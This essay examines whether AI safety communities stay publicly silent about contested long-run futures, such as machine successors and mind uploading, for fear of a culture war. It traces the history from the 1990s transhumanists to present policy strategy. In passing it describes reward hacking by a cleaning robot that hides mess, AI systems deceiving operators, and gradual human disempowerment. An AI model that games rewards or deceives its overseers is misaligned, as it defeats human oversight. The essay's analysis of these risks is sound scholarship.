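# The fear of a culture war over humanity's long-run future, and its effect on AI safety communities

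## What is contested about the long-run future, and how AI safety grew out of that debate

AI safety is research and campaigning to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence. The safety communities are the overlapping groups of researchers, funders and campaigners who do this work, and the forums they use. Their members agree on a good deal about what to avoid, but much less about what the world should become if they succeed. Many say little in public about that future, partly because they fear a culture war that would wreck the agreement on safety.

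Suppose that some centuries from now no humans remain, and the machines that replaced them are conscious, prosperous and content. People who have thought about AI for decades disagree on whether that world would be a success. According to Steven Byrnes's *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rich Sutton expect AI to become a successor species and think that is fine. Byrnes, who works on AI safety himself, would find some consolation in conscious successors if humans died out, but he dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species when most living people presumably don't want one. Someone who values the continuation of humanity for its own sake would consider the same world a total loss. They could all hold these views while agreeing on every fact about that world. This makes it a contested vision of the future, meaning a picture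 of what humanity should become in the long run that large groups reject because of their values, whatever the facts.

### The questions in dispute

The starkest of these questions is whether AI should replace humanity. Successionism is the view that this would be good or acceptable, and for some people the answer depends on whether the successors feel anything. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a future full of technical marvels with no one there to enjoy them.

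If machines can be conscious, people will also disagree about what humans owe them. According to Byrnes, most researchers at the large AI companies picture AI helpers that do what their supervisors want, usually as a step toward something else. Some people may see a society that relies on obedient minds as a slave society. Byrnes argues that even if they are wrong, they will act on this belief and try to bring about independent AI, by lobbying or on their own initiative.

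People disagree over whether it is acceptable to enhance humans or upload their minds. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Uploading is its most extreme proposal. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as scanning a particular brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that network as software on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the person scanned would survive. Their opponents object even to far milder interventions, such as inheritable changes to a child's genes.

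People also disagree about how many people should exist and where they should live. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took the standpoint of a strict utilitarian, for whom the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being. He calculated that settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a hostile working paper on the movement of that name, quotes the passage and objects that it assumes a spacefaring civilisation is humanity's natural goal, when much of the world's population may want something else. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, draws much of its force from numbers of this size. That force depends on whether a life that never begins is a loss. Anyone who thinks it isn't can disregard the 10²⁹ figure, though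 they may still care a great deal about the people who will be born.

Finally, people disagree about who should decide these questions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out two opposed answers for the time after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. In the first, an AI system works out what people would want on reflection and then brings it about. In the second, no person or machine has the right to impose its values, however wise it is, and everyone keeps the right to leave a community whose values they reject. Both answers have trouble with power. The first depends on trusting the AI system that works out what people would want. The second needs an enforcer strong enough to protect everyone's right to leave their community, and nobody could leave that enforcer's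 control.

Some people would rather put off choosing a long-run future because they worry about lock-in, a state in which the values or powers in charge become very hard to change. One proposal is a long reflection, a period after existential risk is low in which humanity decides what future it wants. Another is viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's term for a society that is on track for a near-best future but has not fixed what that future is.

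According to the same essay, people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Mass suffering and extinction are bad under nearly every system of values. An organisation that wants broad support therefore always has a reason to talk about disaster, and much of the history below is about people discovering this.

### What a culture war would be

A culture war is a lasting public conflict in which positions on an issue become marks of group identity and compromise looks like betrayal. Polarisation occurs when opinions on an issue move towards opposed extremes. Partisan sorting occurs when opinions come to line up with party membership, which can happen without anyone's view becoming more extreme.

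Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and half of each party favours modest legal protection for AI systems that may be conscious, while the other half favours none. If the supporters gradually move into the first party and the opponents into the second, the country has sorted, but a national poll would still show the same even split and the same mild opinions. If everyone instead stays in their old party, but supporters come to demand full citizenship for machines and opponents come to demand a ban on building them, opinion has polarised, but each party is still evenly divided.

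A culture war has more to do with what people infer about someone from the position she holds. In the imaginary country, it has begun once neighbours can tell which camp a voter belongs to from her view of machine protection, and a politician who proposes a limited welfare rule loses the trust of her own side. A party cue, a signal from a party's leaders or media about which side of an issue is their supporters' side, can start sorting people into camps and speed up the rest of the process.

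People who fear a culture war over AI may have either of two events in mind. In the first, AI becomes part of the existing conflict between political parties. The parties take opposite sides on regulation or the power of technology companies, for reasons unrelated to posthuman life, and safety rules become associated with one party. In the second, a new conflict begins over humanity's future, and it need not divide people along party lines. A religious conservative and a left-wing environmentalist could well both oppose machines succeeding humanity. Keeping quiet about the far future might delay the second conflict, but it offers little protection against the first, because a party leader can make AI a party issue without knowing about ideas such as mind uploading.

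### The transhumanists of the 1990s

The people who gave AI safety many of its early ideas were at first outspoken. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher studying in California, and a fellow student started a magazine called *Extropy*, a name coined as the opposite of entropy. An institute and an email list followed, and the group called themselves extropians. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the historians of political thought Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier place them in a tradition of transhumanist thinking that began with socialist scientists in Britain after the First World War. The extropians were instead libertarians, hostile to the state and in some cases to all government. More wanted to prepare the way for new species that would branch off from *Homo sapiens*, and his co-founder sketched a self-governing community on the high seas called Extropia.

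The extropians wrote optimistically about the future for an audience of enthusiasts. More's list of principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "dynamic optimism". Bostrom recalls that many people first met transhumanist views on the extropians' mailing list in the mid-1990s, and that the quality of the discussion varied, "putting it mildly". Even this small group did not agree on what the future would look like. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, identifies three conceptions of the posthuman future in mostly American sources from the 1960s onward, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar.

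In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier gatherings. The movement's language shifted towards safety, fair access and individual choice. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) gave the political reasoning for this shift. He argued that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty, and so had no answer to people who worried whether the new technologies would be safe or fairly shared. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

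These writers adopted a more respectable tone but still stated their goal openly, so anyone could read it and object. Pearce called for using drugs and, later, genetic engineering to abolish suffering in humans and animals, so that "gradients of bliss" would motivate people in place of pleasure and pain.

### The bioethics quarrel of the early 2000s

One of the most prominent objectors was Leon Kass, who chaired the Council on Bioethics that advised President George W. Bush. He worried more that attempts to master human nature would succeed than that they would fail, because success might dehumanise people by draining the meaning from sex, work, eating and the course of a life. Kass also defended what he called the wisdom of repugnance. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, but held that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words, and so should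 be considered.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the same council, called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea". He argued that liberal democracy rests on some quality that all humans share and that gives them equal dignity and rights. He called this quality Factor X but did not define it. If the rich or the bold engineered it out of their descendants, he argued, the basis for equality would be lost. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went further in 2002 and proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. They predicted that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first.

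Bostrom answered these critics in several ways. He replied to Kass's appeal to dignity with a wider conception of dignity that posthumans could have too. He and the philosopher Toby Ord also challenged what they saw as a bias towards the status quo. They proposed asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who again says no must give a reason to believe that the present level, which did not evolve for anyone's good, is the best one. The drawbacks of any transition could be such a reason.

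Bostrom responded to the forecast of genocide by agreeing that killing or enslaving either group would be an atrocity, but he denied that gene therapy for memory or health was likely to lead to that. He added that if people ever gained the power to create a single entity that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, doing so without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards could indeed count as a crime against humanity.

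Much of this account comes from Bostrom's own history of the movement, in which he was summarising his opponents' views. Bell and Taillandier cover a wider range of critics, including the philosophers Jürgen Habermas, who saw a threat to equality and autonomy, and Michael Sandel, who saw a threat to moral virtue, so the dispute extended well beyond the American right. Bostrom himself found it odd that right-wing religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists, who had little else in common, both opposed the genetic modification of humans. Hughes, who took part in the dispute, concluded that the politics of biology was becoming a new dimension of opinion, alongside economics and culture. A new conflict of this kind is the second of the two fears.

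This line of conflict was only partly new, though, and it ran close to older ones. Few transhumanists held conservative views on culture, a Republican president had appointed the council, and embryo research was already dividing the public.

### The turn to existential risk

During this quarrel, in 2002, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for an event that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology, both of which the transhumanists had hoped for, ranked high on his list of such risks.

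Only the first half of the definition is easy to agree on. The second half, whether humanity has lost its potential, depends on what that potential was, which reopens every question in the list above. Gleiberman collects passages that show how broadly the second half can be read. Bostrom told an interviewer that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2018 that never building general AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. For Kass, a humanity that declined to build such machines might have fulfilled its potential very well.

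The new language suited a different audience. From 2005 to 2024 Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk and the ethics of human enhancement and received money from the technology industry. He disagreed with the extropians about government, arguing that states would have to coordinate against these dangers and that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind could override national sovereignty. Philanthropists took up the case, and Bell and Taillandier estimate that the resulting investment in AI safety has exceeded $300 million since 2015.

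MIRI changed its language as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, named for the idea that self-improving machines would suddenly transform the world. In 2002 it promised donors that smarter-than-human AI would deal directly with cancer, AIDS and world hunger. By then Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI", the problem of giving such a machine acceptable goals. He did not want to write the goals himself, so he proposed an AI that would work out what people would choose if they knew more and reflected better. MIRI later replaced "Friendly AI" with "AI safety", and "the Singularity" with "artificial general intelligence" or "intelligence explosion".

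Scholars interpret this history differently. Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* treats it as a series of changing political and moral stories about the posthuman, from utopia to the protection of civilisation. Gleiberman sees a strategy in which transhumanists, having learned that open enthusiasm made them enemies, admitted the dangers of their favourite technologies to disarm criticism while still promoting them. She calls effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving that became the main source of funding for AI safety, a "Trojan horse" for this programme.

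Part of her case is strong. The same people and several of the same goals appear on both sides of the change, and she can cite a strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists that stressing safety and fairness would win them public support. The claim of disguise is weaker, because Bostrom hardly hid the goal. He published on enhancement and on extinction in the same years under his own name. The worry about machines also did not begin with people who needed a better image. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces it through Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computing pioneer Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener already saw the danger in the purpose that people put into the machine.

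### Technical agendas and the extinction statement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014, but it did not persuade most of the researchers who could work on the problem. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

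What reached them was a change of subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, turned the worry into an engineering agenda of five problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) takes as the point where philosophical concern became a technical programme. The 2016 paper explains them with a cleaning robot:

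- negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room;
- reward hacking: it earns its reward for a clean floor by covering the mess up;
- scalable oversight: it has to learn what its owner wants when the owner can check only a little of its work;
- safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in a socket;
- robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

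None of this depends on a view about posthuman life, so a follower of Kass and a follower of More could write the same code for the same robot. The technical literature of these years was silent on which future to choose, and even the risk of extinction dropped out of it. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* opened by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The approach did gain an audience. A year later the field still had no conference of its own, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), but its workshops had become a regular part of the main machine-learning conferences.

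AI ethics developed as a separate field alongside AI safety in the same decade. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI ethics gained momentum from visible, documented harms of systems already in use, while AI safety drew its first questions from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and was slow to consider the wider social effects of AI. The phrase "urgent risks" covers both fields' near-term concerns, which range from harms already occurring to the danger of losing control over AI within years.

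By then AI safety was also a social world. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study it as sociologists study a scientific community. They trace its core to three ideas, effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and say these spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes their statement that the community's members are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". The statement doesn't mention anything the members want to bring about.

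ChatGPT gave the field a mass audience at the end of 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the intended readers were governments and the general public.

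The sentence doesn't describe a desired future. It also omits the half of Bostrom's definition about potential, which is the part that depends most on a person's values. People who hope uploaded minds will settle space could sign it, as could people who want humanity to stay on Earth in its present form. Successionists, who want worthy machines to succeed humanity, might hesitate, but they could still oppose extinction caused by machines they consider unworthy.

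The older writings are still public, and critics of the field have read them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the chain of ideas that runs from transhumanism and extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace the whole chain to the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge in a critique of how the field treats race. Tracing this history can show where ideas and money came from, but it is poor evidence of what today's researchers want, especially since many of them are new. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for the field, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and few of those applicants are likely to have found the field through a 1990s mailing list.

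## The case for keeping contested futures out of public debate

### What people have said about their silence

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who helped write the ARCHES agenda, gives the clearest account of why people avoid the subject. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), he recalled that influential members of the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, had for a time deliberately avoided discussing how multiple parties with different aims would share control of powerful AI. They feared that businesses and heads of state would start to worry about whose values AI would serve, and would then "go to war with each other, ideologically or physically". Critch had sometimes kept quiet for the same reason.

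Critch also quotes Yudkowsky on the early years of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Yudkowsky remembered a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" in the field. He said it was a fragile equilibrium that he had to fight for whenever somebody sniffed "Friendly to who?", mocking his phrase "Friendly AI". He held Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly responsible for destroying it, though he allowed that somebody much weaker might have done the same for far less money.

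The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Critch, gave a milder reason for avoiding arguments about who should hold power. In his experience, they derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of how conflicts over AI might play out. He had therefore explicitly decided to favour measures that benefit everybody, above all those that make it less likely that "no one gets what they want". He thought his colleagues also mostly avoided arguing about who should hold power, but studied conflict a great deal. He guessed that 10 to 20% of the work in his own community dealt with several AI systems interacting, compared with under 2% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020.

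All three men were talking about a struggle for control of AI, mainly between companies, states and their leaders. None of them mentioned machine successors or mind uploading as a topic to avoid. Their testimony shows that some influential people avoided the question of whose values should prevail because they feared a fight. It only indirectly supports the idea that people avoid discussing posthuman life for fear of a culture war among the public.

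A wider habit of discussing AI in private may also have kept the far future out of public debate, regardless of any fear of a culture war. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety traditionally "excluded the public by design", and its advocates preferred to deal directly with researchers, executives and policymakers.

### Other explanations for the silence

Critch had another motive besides fear of a war. When he was a graduate student, between about 2010 and 2013, he would tell other students that AI might end humanity. They would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be, and the conversation rarely came back to extinction. He came to resist people who raised that question, and later met the same resistance when he began raising it himself.

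In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence discuss why hopes for AI shrank as the technology drew nearer, without mentioning a culture war. They say that people who think extinction is likely and close concentrate on avoiding it, and that policy staff leave out "sci-fi upsides to look less weird". They add that recent progress has pulled researchers towards concrete work on machine learning.

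Other people doubt that they could influence the far future even if they knew what they wanted. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* expresses a strong intuition that the effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years and particularly over centuries. On this view, campaigning for a particular posthuman society is a poor use of time.

Researchers who want results also have good reason to work on something other than contested futures, since there may be nothing practical they can do about them. Charbel Raphael, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes work on extinction as resting on a narrower claim, that people can look for ways to lower the probability of extinction without estimating the welfare of every possible future. Whether lowering it is good is a separate judgement. *Group biases in long term policy design* adds that people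 usually cannot test a long-term policy before adopting it, and that they will dispute afterwards whether it helped, except in extreme cases such as the destruction of mankind.

Finally, people agree more easily about disasters than about ideals, so a group whose members hold many philosophies could end up talking mostly about disasters even if no one decided that it should.

These motives would lead people to behave differently. A researcher who fears a culture war might discuss uploading freely with friends but avoid the subject around journalists, and would become more careful as it drew more attention. One who fears looking strange might start out the same way, but would relax once the subject became respectable. Someone who thinks no one can influence the far future would have little to say about it to friends or journalists.

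The safety communities discuss rival futures at length on their own forums, which suggests that uncertainty doesn't fully explain their public silence. But those discussions don't help distinguish fear of a culture war from fear of embarrassment. The evidence on motives comes from a few people describing themselves or, more often, their colleagues. None of them surveyed researchers to find out how common each motive is, so it is unknown how much of the silence comes from fear of a culture war.

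### The argument in five premises

The case for silence doesn't depend on how many people hold it. None of the people quoted above states it in full, but their reasons fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. Almost every value system opposes human extinction.
2. Value systems disagree about the best future.
3. Public debate about the best future makes each group see the others' success as its own defeat.
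4. That division blocks safety policy, or speeds up a race to impose one's own values.
5. The questions can wait until the danger has passed.

If all five are true, people who want to prevent extinction should keep contested visions out of public debate for now, even if they care deeply about those visions.

Almost every value system opposes extinction, because nearly anything a group hopes to achieve requires people to be alive. That is why people with opposite ideals could support the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

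The exceptions are few, but some of them build AI. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026), the writer Jasmine Sun recalls a man at a conference workshop who was less worried about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Sun does not think this view is common inside the AI companies, but she thinks it makes safety policy much harder to advance. The premise still holds for most people, but whether it is a good guide to politics depends on how much influence the exceptions have.

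Shared opposition to extinction may also be too weak to achieve much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents, in which threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The respondents presumably opposed extinction, but people can oppose it without writing to their representatives, so a coalition built on that opposition may have fewer active members than its breadth suggests.

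People with different values disagree about the best future. Kass and More would not have agreed on how society should be governed in the year 3000, and newer proposals are just as far apart. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes a "cosmic bargain", in which humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and leaves the rest to its AI successors in return for a guarantee of survival. People would disagree about whether this is a generous settlement or a surrender.

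Yet part of this disagreement is about facts. The same essay traces people's preferences to a few underlying beliefs, including which threats are gravest and whether attack or defence will have the advantage. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with an engineered virus will tolerate more concentrated power than someone who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship. New evidence about viruses could bring these two closer without changing either one's values, but it would not help resolve the dispute between Byrnes and the successionists, which is about values. The premise is therefore true, but it is easy to overestimate how much of the disagreement evidence cannot resolve.

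**Public debate makes each group see the others' success as its own defeat.** The economist Robin Hanson described a mechanism that could produce this in *Policy Tug-O-War*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. A government could change its policies in thousands of ways, but public argument concentrates on a few, such as higher or lower taxes. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in US congressional votes. Readers place any new proposal on one of the familiar dimensions, and if they can't tell that the writer is on their side, they suspect he is on the other.

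If Hanson is right, a proposal to legalise mind uploading would soon become left-wing or right-wing, and the public would view it unfavourably. Twelve years later, in another Overcoming Bias post, *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, he quoted survey results in which just over 42% of each American party's supporters viewed the opposition as "downright evil".

The forum post *Given extinction worries, why don't AI researchers* shows what the resulting argument might sound like. Its writer contrasts ordinary people, who want their descendants to flourish, with AI researchers who supposedly care only about their digital creations, and urges people to tell the public about this "pro-extinction mind-set". On this account, no outcome could be welcome to both sides.

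But the example also exposes a weakness in the premise. If someone wants machines to replace humanity, his success would be a defeat for everyone who wants humanity to continue. Debate only informs people of a conflict that already exists, and silence would leave them just as opposed but less aware of it. Keeping quiet helps only where debate makes people see a conflict they could otherwise have avoided, for instance by dividing a very large future so that most groups get most of what they want.

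**Division blocks safety policy or speeds up a race.** The main support for the claim about policy is a theory of American lawmaking from Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, published in Slow Boring. According to the theory, when an issue gets a lot of public attention, the size of each party's majority decides the outcome, and compromise is rare. The parties cooperate much more on issues that get little attention. The Week's *The Secret Congress paradox* gives the example of a 2021 law on drinking water and wastewater, which passed with support from both parties while bills on voting rights and gun control were stuck. If a quarrel about posthuman life drew as much public attention to AI as guns receive, AI safety bills might get stuck as well.

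Congress may be less fragile than this suggests. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) argue that it still builds consensus and makes policy despite polarisation. Their finding is evidence against the idea that division stops all legislation, but weaker evidence against Yglesias and Bazelon's argument, since a Congress that does most of its work out of public view could be both polarised and productive.

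Public attention has also protected safety rules. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht describes how a loose coalition defeated attempts in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI. Its members ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear that AI will end humanity. They agreed on little beyond their dislike of the proposal, but that was enough to block it. Public attention may therefore make it harder to pass a careful safety law but easier to stop a bad one.

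The claim about a race has held up less well. Critch and his colleagues originally kept silent because they feared a race, but by 2021 Critch thought their silence could no longer prevent one. States and companies were already competing. He wrote that avoiding the subject on a forum would not merge OpenAI with DeepMind or undo what the American and Chinese governments had already said about the importance of AI. He could not tell whether the silence had ever helped or whether it had been hubris to think so.

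**The questions can wait.** The other four premises give people a reason to postpone the debate, and this one implies that postponing it for a few decades does little harm. That is true if humanity will be free to choose its future once it is safe. But some of that future may be settled by choices made while people are building advanced AI, in which case silence leaves those choices to whoever happens to be involved at the time.

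### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson compared politics to a tug-of-war between two large teams. A newcomer who joins either team will hardly move the rope, because hundreds of people are already pulling against her. He advised pulling the rope sideways, which moves it because nobody has braced against a pull in that direction.

She is also more likely to be right. Millions of people have argued about whether taxes should be higher, and she has no particular reason to think she knows better. Far fewer have considered which kinds of tax should raise a given amount, so a careful person has a better chance of finding an improvement there.

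Hanson's later post imagines a commentator who argues for spending more on the navy and less on the army. Supporters and opponents of military spending will both suspect a trick. To be believed, she must continue to take no position on total military spending, and it helps if she doesn't come from a navy family. She then appeals to both camps' desire for an effective defence for the money spent.

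Hanson admits that pulling the rope sideways has drawbacks. Loyalists on both sides may attack people who do it, and those people will find it harder to get support or attention. His original post recommends the method only to people who are secure enough to say what they like and can find a relevant audience. Econlib (2007) took one of his points to be that most people look for political comfort. The phrase still caught on as a slogan for changing policy.

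Much AI safety policy suits this method. A campaigner can ask companies to report serious accidents without saying whether she wants a larger or smaller state, much as Hanson's commentator avoids discussing the total budget. By extension, she would keep quiet about whether machines should one day take humanity's place.

The method is harder to apply to the question of machine successors itself. The argument for the navy works because both camps want to win wars, but people who disagree about machine successors share no goal that one policy could serve more efficiently than another. Credibility is also a problem, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky have published their hopes for the far future for decades and, unlike a new recruit, can't now claim to have no position.

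Hanson's advice could support speaking about machine succession as well as staying silent. Political parties do not yet fight over it, so by his own test an argument about it is currently a sideways pull. That would change if large camps formed on opposing sides. Sideways proposals can also be provocative. Hanson's examples include replacing prison with torture and paying cash reparations in place of affirmative action.

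### Two essays about party politics

Much recent advice to the safety communities concerns a simpler kind of restraint, which is staying out of unrelated political causes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, begins with a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute to deflect it and, in between, posts about zoning reform. People start to wonder how serious the threat can be, and then treat it as one more political cause.

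The essay's author accepts that AI safety is political, since it asks governments to regulate powerful companies and sign treaties with rivals. He or she calls the politics that these aims require "load-bearing", and everything else "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. Each hobby opinion costs some credibility with people who disagree with it, and the whole movement shares the bill. Universal language is not enough protection, the author argues, pointing to climate change. The essay therefore proposes three rules:

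- safety organisations should make no endorsements, except perhaps on AI safety, and take no positions outside it;
- the more public a person's role in AI safety, the more she should keep her other causes to herself;
- the movement should actively cultivate champions on both left and right.

Some commenters rejected bipartisanship. One argued that the left already opposes AI, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left had ended up helping AI companies. The author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, and so rejects the belief behind worries about AI's dangers. Republicans also held power, and several of them, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, seemed worried about AI.

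Another commenter offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample to the asteroid story, because he posts about dozens of causes and nobody doubts that he takes climate change seriously. The author thought Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause. A third commenter pointed out that many people in AI safety see their various causes as one problem with a common root, such as a failure of coordination. A fourth called the account of left and right too simple, citing a poll in which almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, favoured action on climate. This commenter expected AI safety to split between nationalists and internationalists instead.

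The essay doesn't measure how much support people lose by voicing off-topic opinions, so its case rests on analogy. Its distinction between load-bearing and hobby politics is still useful for sorting contested questions about the future. The author wants humanity to avoid both death and complete disempowerment. Nobody can campaign against disempowerment without opposing people who want machines to take over, so some debate on that question is load-bearing. By the same standard, debate about settling distant galaxies is hobby politics, and so is most of the argument about human enhancement.

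An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about keeping AI safety out of party conflict offers more practical advice, though its author claims no expertise in the subject and calls the suggestions tentative. The essay uses a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in which a small group of specialists handles an issue for years until a crisis, a social movement or a new moral story brings it into party politics. Policy can then change suddenly. American gun control followed this path after 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms.

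Although the parties are divided over gun control, supporters of both still want to stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The damage from a party conflict over AI would therefore depend on how many safety measures humanity needs. If a few modest ones are enough, those might survive the conflict.

To prevent the conflict, the author recommends that advocates:

- use plain language about shared values, such as concern for future generations, and treat the problem as a technical one where they can, as happened with the ozone layer;
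- stay on neutral terms with AI ethics, which many people associate with the left;
- encourage people of different politics to adopt a common description of the problem, so that no group owns it;
- create a confidential database in which AI companies report incidents, similar to the one used in American aviation;
- hold forums where experts, and often ordinary citizens, discuss the issue before the parties take sides.

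Little of this transfers directly to visions of the future. People who appeal to "future generations" may disagree about who belongs to them. Kass might picture grandchildren, while a transhumanist might picture uploaded minds. An incident database can help settle whether an AI system deceived its operators, but not whether such systems ought to inherit the world. The forums transfer best, since citizens can discuss values as well as facts. But they are a form of debate, so anyone who recommends them for the long-run future is no longer recommending strict silence.

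### Keeping AI low in public attention

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, recommends staying quiet more broadly. In *Seductive Salience* he argues that once part of AI policy attracts a lot of public attention, events that have little to do with AI start to determine it. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters will blame AI, and politicians will tie AI to the issues they already campaign on.

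He therefore distinguishes policies by how much precision they need. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs will never pass without public pressure, so its supporters should have good proposals ready when it comes. Safety rules for the most advanced systems and international treaties need more precision, because in his view a slightly wrong version can do more harm than good, for instance by pushing companies to use their best systems internally, where the public has less control over them. He wants specialists from industry and from the pro-regulation side to work these out away from public attention.

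Leicht thinks both sides can do this because they run political spending operations, and a politician who has not yet taken up an issue has little stake in it and can often be persuaded to talk about something else. He criticises safety advocates for instead encouraging the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to take up the issue. The advocates gained famous allies, but also a bill that he considers badly designed and almost certain to fail. Industry has to do its part too, because companies that refuse every compromise give advocates a reason to stir up the public, and may end up with much worse rules.

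The obvious objection is that keeping these questions out of public debate is undemocratic, and Leicht says that this keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first, and that voters can judge the results, most naturally at the next presidential election. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. It cites a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down law in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that one organised side, which was not the public, turned up at every stage. Leicht would reply that the pro-regulation side now has money and expertise of its own. That is a fair answer to the fear that industry will always win, but funding more advocates does not give the public a say.

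Low public attention to AI may not last, and a strategy that depends on it becomes less useful as attention rises. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht from the summer of 2026, opens with the observation that the salience of AI feels very different from even six months earlier, with protests against data centres spreading across the United States.

The strategy gives a modest reason for discretion about contested visions. A prediction that machines will replace humanity is much easier to remember than a reporting threshold in a safety bill, so advocates who publicise such visions could draw attention to negotiations that need privacy. But most of the attention Leicht expects will come from jobs, child safety and anger at technology companies. People who want to make that future a public issue can also do so without the safety communities' help, as did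 the forum writer who wanted the public to hear about a "pro-extinction mind-set".

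## The case for debating the long-run future now

### Waiting could leave the choice to markets and states

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that people will still have the power to answer questions about the long-run future once the danger from AI has passed. Those who favor silence assume that the questions can wait until then. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" and explained its argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

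Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over society that could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Companies would replace workers with cheaper, more reliable machines, until it seemed irresponsible for a hospital to use a human surgeon. Governments would then have less reason to treat their citizens well. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property made economies grow. Citizens who lived on a state income would have good reason to spend their days campaigning for a larger one, and a government that found a way to ignore them would have an advantage over one that didn't. Machines would also produce more of the culture, partly for other machines, so ideas could spread without benefiting people. All of this could happen without anyone intending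 it, because each owner would only be trying to keep up with competitors.

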